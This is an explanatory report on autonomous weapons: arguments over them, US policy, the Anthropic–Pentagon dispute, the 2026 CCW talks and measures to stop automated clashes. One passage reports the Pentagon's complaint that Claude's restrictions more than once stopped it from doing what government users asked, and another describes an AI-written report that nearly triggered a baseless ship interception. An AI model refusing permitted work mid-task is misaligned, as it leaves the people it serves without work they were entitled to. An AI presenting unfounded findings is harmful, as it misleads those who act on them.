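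The argument from human dignity applies even if autonomous weapons make no errors. Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who was the UN's expert on unlawful killings, argued that a machine should not decide who dies because it cannot understand what a life is worth. Someone killed by software for matching a pattern has nobody to appeal to, even if the killing is lawful. Critics usually reply that artillery shells and landmines do not consider their victims either, that a soldier may kill with contempt, and that it makes little difference to the dead whether a person or a program chose them.

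That reply is a strong answer to the claim that being killed by a machine is always worse for the victim. It is a weaker answer to the worry that the people doing the killing could kill thousands without anyone having considered a single one of them. When a shell is fired, somebody has at least decided to fire at that place at that time. People who share this worry will want a ban on targeting humans however good the software becomes, but the dignity argument gives them no reason to ban a drone that attacks unoccupied radars.

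Even flawless autonomous weapons would raise concerns about stability, and they might be more destabilizing than flawed ones. Two such systems could still drive each other into a flash war, and states would be more tempted to use a reliable weapon in a first strike. The best counterargument is that players in Lin-Greenberg's wargames showed restraint after losing a drone, though the games did not test fast exchanges between machines.

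A perfect weapon would also strengthen the argument that armies need weapons that keep working when jammed and can respond to threats too fast for a person to handle. The Red Cross proposal partly meets this need by allowing autonomous weapons to defend against missiles and attack tanks. But both sides in Ukraine also use drones to kill large numbers of infantry, so a ban on autonomous weapons that target people would deprive armies there of a useful weapon. If only one side obeyed the ban, it would be at a disadvantage.

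### American policy under revision

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, in 2012 and last updated it in January 2023. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* points out that the directive has never banned autonomous weapons or required a human in the loop. Instead, senior officials must review any non-exempt autonomous weapon before the armed forces develop it and again before they deploy it, according to DoD ManTech, a Pentagon office. Cyber weapons are exempt.

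The Pentagon's review of autonomous weapons may have stopped very little. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet needed the review. Either nobody had proposed a weapon autonomous and lethal enough to require it, or the Pentagon had waived the requirement. The deputy defense secretary can waive most of the review for urgent military need. The Pentagon must tell Congress about any waiver within 30 days and explain why it granted it, according to a summary of the law in AGORA, a database of AI legislation.

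On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum telling the armed forces to adopt AI faster and the Pentagon to rewrite the directive (Arms Control Today, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*; DefenseScoop, *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, 2026). Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, gives a deadline of 90 days, which fell in early September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met it.

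Senator Ruben Gallego objected to a hurried rewrite of the 2023 rules. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Gallego (2026) wrote that the rules make sure weapons work as intended, stay within a set area and can be stopped. He asked how the Pentagon would protect American troops and allies if it shortened testing or reduced operators' control. Some of the rules protect the user's own side, which the Patriot shootdowns showed can also be at risk.

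Congress could make parts of the directive harder to remove. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes a defence bill that would write some of the directive's testing rules into law and require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons. The bill would also require human judgment over the use of force, but does not define what that judgment would involve. Meanwhile, the Pentagon is moving ahead with its new Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026) reported in December, in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, that a memo had set deadlines for planning the command, two months after Hegseth proposed it.

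### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic's contracts ruled out using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. According to the court record in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to drop these limits. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The Pentagon then designated it a supply-chain risk and ordered its products removed from military systems within 180 days.

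Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* reports that Anthropic said it would not license Claude for fully autonomous weapons until its models could be trusted not to hit civilians or friendly soldiers. This objection is about present reliability, so it would no longer apply once a model was reliable enough. The company also argues in court that the government may not punish a supplier for refusing to sell on its terms.

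The Pentagon argues that elected leaders and the officials they appoint should decide how the armed forces fight, within the law, and that a supplier should not have a veto. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Pentagon also objected to Claude's built-in restrictions, which had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and that the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about whether the contract barred Claude's use in an overseas operation then under way. A commander has good reason to worry about software that may refuse a task in the middle of an operation.

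Those concerns justify choosing another supplier more clearly than they justify the designation, which also bars military contractors from using Claude. Hiebert, citing the Wall Street Journal and Axios, writes that American forces relied on Claude in Iran within hours of the Pentagon announcing the designation on 27 February. This weakens the claim that the model was an urgent danger, although an army cannot replace software overnight during a war.

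Courts have split over two parallel designations that the Pentagon made against Anthropic under different laws. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic rejected an essential contract term, not because the company supports regulating AI. It also found that balancing such security risks is a job for the president and the defence secretary.

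On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility, and that the Pentagon skipped the notice Congress requires. The September panel had found the notice adequate. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, considered a rehearing likely because the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision when that article appeared on 20 November.

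The dispute has had little direct effect on the drones now in use, which run small image-recognition programs rather than large language models. But it shows how weak a company's own limits are when the buyer has other suppliers. OpenAI reached a deal with the Pentagon on the day of the designation. Its national security chief said the agreement was safe because the military could use the models only through the cloud, so nobody could build them into a weapon. Cloud-only access would keep a model off a drone, but it would not by itself stop a model on a distant server from choosing the drone's targets.

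### Where other governments stand

Russia says that humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons and that the talks must weigh humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. In May 2023 a Russian diplomat acknowledged that many delegations put human control first, then added, "For the Russian Federation, the priorities are somewhat different."

In 2018 China said it would support a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. It defined these weapons as systems that nobody can stop and that learn in ways people do not expect, a definition so narrow that the ban would not have covered most real weapons. Georgetown University researchers whom Hiebert cites found Chinese military requests for AI that can identify and strike targets on land, at sea and in space. They suggest that China's leaders want automation partly because they distrust their own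 officers. More than half of the most senior officers have lost their posts since 2022. Personalist rulers elsewhere may have the same motive for automation.

Israel opposes binding rules and voted against the UN's 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons. Ukraine has been less outspoken. Its digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, called fully autonomous drones "a logical and inevitable next step" in 2023, and Ukraine did not join the 42 states that asked in 2025 to move to negotiations. But it did not vote against the 2025 resolution or abstain, and it co-sponsored a broader one on military AI. Because Ukraine is fighting for survival, it has an obvious interest in staying free to use autonomous weapons and in keeping the support of European states that want rules.

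Some countries with modern weapons have also joined the demand for a treaty. France, Germany, Italy and Pakistan all joined the 42-state statement, which left open whether the new rules should be binding. But *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey had resisted binding rules in November 2026, along with the United States and Israel. France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany supported an "international instrument" without insisting on a protocol.

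### From the first talks to early 2026

States party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) held their first meeting on autonomous weapons in 2014 and gave the work to a group of governmental experts in 2017. In November 2023 they told the group to formulate elements of an instrument by the end of 2026, without deciding whether it would be binding. From 2024 the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, revised a draft as the talks went on.

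Frustration with the pace led some states to the UN General Assembly, where no single country has a veto. In May 2025, 96 states attended two days of consultations in New York. They discussed subjects that the CCW largely leaves out, such as police use of autonomous weapons and the risk that armed groups will obtain them. The Assembly has also passed three resolutions on the weapons, none of which binds anyone:

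| Year | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 |
| 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 |

The vote totals hardly changed between 2024 and 2025, but the United States went from supporting the resolution to opposing it, and Israel went from abstaining to opposing it. Belarus, Burundi, North Korea and Russia cast the other votes against it in 2025, while China abstained. Bruun and colleagues attribute the American and Israeli changes to several likely causes, including the new US administration, international tensions and the resolution's wording. The resolution called for work "with a view to future negotiations", so a state that voted for it did not necessarily support a treaty.

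On the same day in December 2025, the Assembly adopted the broader resolution on military AI by 167 votes to 5, with the United States, Russia and Israel again opposed. The resolution called for three days of informal discussions in Geneva the following June.

Governments that dislike treaties do not always accept voluntary principles either. A series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain has produced non-binding declarations. China endorsed the first in 2023, and more than 60 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed the second in 2024. At the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed. The United States, China, Russia and Israel did not sign.

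The February declaration drew on an expert commission's report that called for human responsibility throughout a system's life and for barring AI from authorising nuclear strikes. Horowitz, whom Hiebert quotes, warned of a growing gap between talks that stress the risks of military AI and armed forces hurrying to adopt it. The refusals suggest that fear of legal obligation is not the only obstacle. But the United States had signed a similar text less than two years earlier, so the next government could change position again.

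### The November 2026 review conference

The CCW's members began meeting in Geneva on 16 November 2026 to decide what should follow the experts' work. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a legally binding protocol by 2028. About a dozen states and the Red Cross wanted to finish within a year. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had long asked for a deal by the end of 2026. According to Jurist, a legal news service, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

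The conference needed consensus, so in practice any member could block a decision. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and kept out observers, including the European Union, so the delegates continued informally. The United States proposed five more years of talks on voluntary guidelines.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed the drafts as they changed. He works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, and some of his account of the closed sessions relies on what delegates told him. The sequence shows how a large majority ended up with much less than it wanted:

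| Time | What the draft proposed |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mainly restate existing law, adding rules where appropriate |
| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with binding and non-binding parts |
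| Saturday, about 2:00 a.m. | Negotiate an instrument that includes prohibitions and restrictions, with no mention of binding force |
| Saturday, 3:30 a.m. | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

Delegates said that the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions allowing any negotiations. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that countries that wanted a treaty gave way in the last hours because they feared leaving with nothing. The conference announced the deal at about 4:30 a.m.

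Under the agreement, the expert group will work on an instrument in 2027 and 2028 and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. States will decide its legal form, again by consensus, only after they have drafted it. The conference president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, told AFP that the process should work out which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which lawful ones states could still regulate, according to The New Indian Express.

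The Swiss government called the new mandate a significant step forward, while Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, praised a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could see the glass as half full or half empty. The mandate is slightly stronger than the 2023 one because states have moved from formulating elements of an instrument to working on the instrument itself. But the countries that blocked a treaty gave up almost nothing and can block one again in 2028.

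Postponing the question of legal form might still help, because a government may be more willing to discuss detailed limits if it has not yet agreed to be bound by them. The danger is that the majority weakens the limits to keep Russia and the United States in the talks, and those two then refuse to make even the weaker version binding.

### Leaving the CCW

States have negotiated weapons bans outside the CCW before. In 1996 its members strengthened their rules on landmines but could not agree to ban those that target people. Canada invited willing governments to write a separate treaty, and 122 states signed it in December 1997. Norway did much the same for cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, after CCW members failed to agree on negotiations in 2006. States adopted that treaty in 2008. No single country could block the text in either negotiation.

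The treaties banning anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions achieved a good deal without the United States, Russia and China, which never joined either. Members of the landmine treaty destroyed tens of millions of stored mines, and legal trade in them almost stopped. Recorded casualties fell by more than half in the treaty's first fifteen years, although clearance work and the end of several wars also contributed. The United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and approved sending it anti-personnel mines in 2024.

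Countries can also leave a weapons treaty when they feel threatened. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland withdrew from the landmine treaty in 2025 and early 2026 because they feared Russia, and Lithuania left the cluster-munitions treaty as well. These countries would presumably worry just as much about giving up autonomous drones.

Landmines were also easier to campaign against than autonomous weapons are. By the 1990s they had killed or maimed civilians in dozens of countries, and many officers thought armies could do without them. Autonomous weapons have few documented victims so far, and armed forces expect them to become more useful. They are also harder to define, since a software update may be enough to turn a permitted drone into a prohibited one.

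States could also pursue a treaty through the General Assembly, which can adopt one by vote, without consensus. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked a treaty on the arms trade at a conference that required consensus. Its supporters took the same text to the Assembly, which adopted it a few days later by 154 votes to 3. The Assembly also set up the talks that produced the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined that treaty, and the Assembly cannot force any state to do so.

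A treaty without the major powers could work reasonably well if the aim is to protect civilians from the armed forces of countries that join and to make the weapons less respectable elsewhere. It would do little to prevent an accidental clash between American and Chinese drones, because neither country would have promised anything. To prevent such clashes, a weaker agreement that both countries accept might be more useful than a strict one that neither signs.

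In 1995 the members of the CCW banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, before armies had used them widely. The United States, Russia and China all joined the ban. They gave up little because they could keep lasers for measuring distances and guiding bombs. Their armed forces would have to give up more under a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and probably more still as they buy more of these weapons.

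Løvold concludes that states serious about binding rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW. Most states still preferred the CCW in 2025, however, and Bruun and colleagues observed that its previous mandate made governments cautious about acting in other forums until it expired. The new mandate could have the same effect until the end of 2028.

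## Measures to stop a clash from spreading

The CCW's members have until the end of 2028 to draft an instrument on autonomous weapons, and they may never make it binding. Armed forces can limit their own weapons sooner, and rivals can agree on hotlines or rules of conduct without settling what counts as an autonomous weapon. These measures could keep an accident or a misreading from starting a war, though they would not stop a government that wants one.

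### Approval before the first shot

If a person has to approve the first shot, software that mistakes a glint of sunlight for a launch cannot start an exchange of fire by itself. Approval takes time that a ship under missile attack does not have, so a workable rule would exempt weapons that only shoot down incoming missiles and drones. With other weapons, a force that waits for approval may lose some drones to an opponent that doesn't wait, but Lin-Greenberg's wargames suggest that this loss is bearable.

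Requiring a person to approve an attack does not work if that person sees only what the software displays, as a Patriot crew did before shooting down a British Tornado jet. A second kind of sensor, or a radio call to the suspected attacker, would make approval a better safeguard.

If a drone must hold its fire whenever it loses contact, an enemy can disarm it by jamming its signal with a radio transmitter. Armies at war are therefore likely to drop this rule early. The rule is more useful in a tense peace, when losing a few drones matters less than avoiding an unwanted war.

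### Limits on area, time and targets

A clash can spread when a weapon hits a bystander or a third country's forces. Limits on where and for how long a weapon may operate, and on what it may attack, make this less likely. Suppose a drone has a 0.1% chance of meeting and attacking something it should have spared for every hour it searches ten square kilometres. Searching a hundred square kilometres for six hours is 60 times the exposure and raises the risk to about 5.8% (1 − 0.999⁶⁰).

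Limits on operating time and area reduce military usefulness most for weapons that search for mobile targets, such as missile launchers deep in enemy territory, because those searches need a lot of time and space. Geographical limits can also fail without warning, since a drone that relies on satellite navigation may cross a border without detecting it if someone sends it false signals.

### Pauses, recall and timers

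An automatic pause is meant to keep a clash from spreading after the first shots. A drone fleet could, for example, fire back once and then hold its fire for a minute unless an officer orders otherwise. In the 2010 flash crash, a five-second trading halt was enough to stop a loop of automated selling.

A pause in firing can calm an exchange even if only one side adopts it, but it gives an enemy who intends to attack a minute to do so without return fire. Keeping missile defences active during the pause would reduce that advantage but not remove it.

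Recalling a weapon requires a working radio link, which an enemy can jam, but a timer inside the weapon can make it harmless without one. A 1907 Hague convention required unanchored contact mines to become harmless within an hour of their users losing control of them, and torpedoes to become harmless if they missed. Timers somewhat reduce how long a weapon can operate, and they do not prevent mistakes in the first few minutes of use.

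### Joint approval of orders

Requiring two people to approve an attack order, or a change to a fleet's target list, would prevent a leader with a grievance from launching an attack alone. The best-known example used to support this rule comes from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when American ships dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. By one crew member's account, the captain wanted to ready a nuclear torpedo, and Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be aboard, talked him out of it. Other veterans doubt that the submarine came that close to firing.

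Requiring a second person to approve a response slows it and gives the enemy another person to kill or cut off. The requirement offers little protection if the leader picks a loyalist or if both people rely on the same faulty report. The second person should therefore have a separate source of information and a job that the leader cannot easily take away.

### Testing against unfamiliar opponents

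Before deploying an autonomous weapon, armed forces could test it for dangerous interactions with opposing software that a separate team writes and keeps secret from the weapon's developers. This costs money and delays deployment but does not reduce the weapon's battlefield performance, so it should be among the easiest measures to accept.

Simulated tests provide only limited evidence that an autonomous weapon is safe. If a drone gets through 1,000 simulated encounters without firing wrongly, its true error rate could still be as high as 0.3%, since a drone with that error rate would pass the test about 5% of the time. At that rate, a fleet with 2,000 real encounters a year would fire wrongly in about six of them. These figures apply only if real opponents behave like the simulated ones. Two rival states could in principle test their programs against each other in a neutral simulator, but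 each would learn how to beat the other.

### Hotlines and notice of exercises

A hotline helps a government find out whether a strike against it was deliberate. The United States and the Soviet Union set one up in 1963, after messages during the Cuban missile crisis had taken hours to arrive. In June 1967, when Israeli forces attacked the American ship Liberty, President Johnson used it to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading towards the area were going to help the ship.

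Hotlines require states to give up almost no military capability, but they help only if officials use them. India took two days to explain its stray missile in 2022, although the Indian and Pakistani armies already had a hotline. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defense secretary. A call also takes minutes, so it can help in an exchange of fire between autonomous weapons only if a pause has already stopped the firing.

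Notice of exercises applies earlier, when one side might mistake a drill for preparations to attack. Under the Vienna Document, members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe promise at least 42 days' notice of exercises with 9,000 or more troops. A state can still use an exercise as cover for an attack, as Russia did in Belarus before it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. For autonomous forces, the notice would have to list which systems will be in automatic mode, because outside observers cannot see that setting. In RAND's wargame, such a notice before the allied naval exercise might have mattered as much as the number of ships.

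### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

American and Soviet crews used to harass each other at sea. In May 1967 the American destroyer Walker collided with two Soviet ships in two days, and a year later a Soviet bomber crashed after flying low near an American aircraft carrier.

In the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union promised that their ships would follow the international rules for avoiding collisions, stay out of the way while shadowing each other, and signal their manoeuvres. Crews would not simulate attacks by pointing guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships. The navies would report incidents through their attachés and meet every year to discuss them. The agreement did not limit either fleet or provide for inspections, which were hardly needed because captains could see for themselves whether the other side was pointing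 guns at their ships.

According to figures that the political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones published in 1985, dangerous incidents at sea between the United States and the Soviet Union fell from more than 100 a year in the late 1960s to about 40 in the year to June 1983. Better relations in the 1970s could explain part of the drop, but not why the number was still low in 1983, one of the tensest years of the Cold War. The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the two countries therefore probably contributed.

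The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement had limits. In February 1988, two Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea because the governments disagreed about whether the Americans had a right to be there. Dangerous encounters did become less frequent after the agreement, but no incident before 1972 had led to war either, so we cannot conclude from this record that the agreement prevented one.

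### An agreement for autonomous systems

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, which would create a forum for states to share information about the military systems they deploy that use machine learning. He suggests building on the existing talks between China and the United States about incidents at sea.

The Chinese and US militaries met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026 and reviewed how they had applied their existing rules for encounters between ships and aircraft, according to China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026). They also discussed topics for 2027, and uncrewed craft would be an obvious one. China broke off these talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, so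 they can stop when tension rises.

An agreement on drones could set minimum distances, require uncrewed craft to send a signal, and forbid them to approach a warship as if attacking. The other side could observe whether the drones followed these rules. A yearly meeting would be far too slow to stop an exchange already under way, but it could keep a fault from causing a second incident. This matters more with software than with captains because every drone in a fleet may share the same fault.

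Explaining an incident honestly would be harder than it was in 1972. A navy can blame a reckless captain without revealing much, but a rival could use a full account of why a drone swerved to make it swerve again.

### The verification problem

Rules about observable behaviour avoid a verification problem that almost any stricter agreement would face. An inspector may find no difference between a drone that needs a person's approval to attack and an otherwise identical one that does not, and the owner can change the software the night after the inspection. Reading the code would not solve this problem either. Researchers are studying the internal structure of neural networks to work out what the networks have learned, but Fujimoto and Benz write that these methods do not yet provide conclusive evidence that experts would generally accept.

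Inspectors could examine a weapon's hardware to check whether it can fire without human approval. Looking for powerful chips is a poor test, since the same chip can handle navigation. A sealed lock on the firing circuit that opens only on a signal from a separate control station would be better, because inspectors could check the seal. They would also need to confirm that the control station is operated by a person rather than a program that approves everything.

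In 2013, Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that states log each attack, including the human decision behind it. The state would calculate a short cryptographic code from each record and deposit the code with an outside body. Any later change to the record would produce a different code. If another state complained, investigators could check the record of that attack against its code without seeing the other records. This would help a government prove that an attack was an accident. But the code would show only that the record had not changed since the deposit, so a state could still invent a human approval and log it immediately, or leave an attack out.

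Limits on the number of weapons depend less on trust than other measures do. States could count every armed uncrewed ship or large aircraft as autonomous, whatever its owner claimed about the software. The 1991 START treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union similarly counted each missile of a given type as carrying an agreed number of warheads. A limit would also cap the damage from an automated exchange. But it would be nearly useless for small drones, which factories make by the million and soldiers can assemble from civilian parts. States that rely on large numbers of cheap weapons to offset a stronger enemy would also resist it.

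Kimball wants nuclear-armed states to report regularly on the AI tools they use in nuclear operations and submit to independent audits. He also suggests technical talks on automated "firebreaks", barriers in command systems that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. Firebreaks seem more achievable than audits because a state could build them without giving outsiders access to the most secret part of its armed forces.

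Fujimoto and Benz conclude that it may be too early for arms control on AI. They point to the confidence-building measures of the Cold War, which reduced risk through openness and cooperation instead of agreed limits. This approach is sensible for the next few years, though openness about a weapon's software is hard to verify for the same reasons that limits are.

### The Political Declaration

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy in 2023. It is voluntary and separate from the summit declarations that the United States and China declined to sign in February 2026. States that endorse it accept that they should, among other things, test military AI throughout its life, train users to avoid automation bias, and be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways.

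By Horowitz's count, sixty countries have endorsed the declaration, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea. China and Russia have not, so it does least for the pairs of states most likely to clash. It has no inspections or penalties. An early version called for human control over nuclear weapons, but the final text dropped that call. The declaration may be most useful as a checklist for armed forces that have not yet written their own rules.

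### What China and the United States have agreed

Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026 and in Shenzhen in November. The written results mostly concern dialogue. The only evidence for the apparent limit on weapons is a statement by one official.

| Commitment | Form | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits | Written, by both governments, September | Whether it will cover weapons |
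| A channel for AI incidents | Written, by both governments, September | What counts as an incident and who answers |
| A memorandum on military crisis communication | Written, September: a promise to conclude one | The text and the date |
| Human involvement in military decisions that use AI | Spoken, by the US Treasury secretary, November | What "involved" and "major" mean |

Xinhua's September text, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), lists the dialogue and the channel in two sentences. The White House fact sheet from the same month, quoted in IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), has almost the same wording but calls the technology "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. In *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, Wu (2026) reported for the Associated Press that the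 Chinese statement was "light on details".

The incident channel between the United States and China was still only a concept in late September, according to Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site. The two countries had not settled who decides whether an incident is serious enough to report. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the US side, and China had not said who would handle the channel. If it runs through finance officials, naval officers will need a separate channel to report that a drone has fired by mistake.

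Huxiu connects the channel to an American plan to intercept a Chinese ship based on an AI-written report. Citing CNN, it says aircraft were already in the air when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. CNN published the story two days before the negotiators met, but neither government has linked the incident to the channel, and the timing is weak evidence of a connection. The channel would not have caught the mistake, because the Americans believed the report until one of their own analysts checked it. It could have helped only if the boarding had gone ahead and Washington had needed to explain it.

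The proposed US-China memorandum on preventing military incidents is closer to what such an officer would need. *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that officials discussed crisis communication on 2 and 3 November and considered additional channels. Less than two weeks later, disagreements within the US administration were slowing work on the memorandum, according to South China Morning Post reporting summarised in *США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов* (Церковный, 2026).

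Bessent described the November understanding to CNBC the day after the Shenzhen meeting. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, then that it should not be autonomous "for major military actions". A rule limited to major actions would not cover a drone boat that fires on a patrol vessel, and a flash war would start with an incident that small.

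Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke noted that China's account called for keeping AI "always under human control", but that phrase could also apply to a chatbot. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. The wider politics are not encouraging either. On the day Trump and Xi met, Euronews published *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

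Xi and Trump agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for stable relations, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), and they are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. They could put Bessent's sentence in writing there without either country giving up a weapon. Signing the crisis memorandum would probably be more help to two crews whose drones had just collided.
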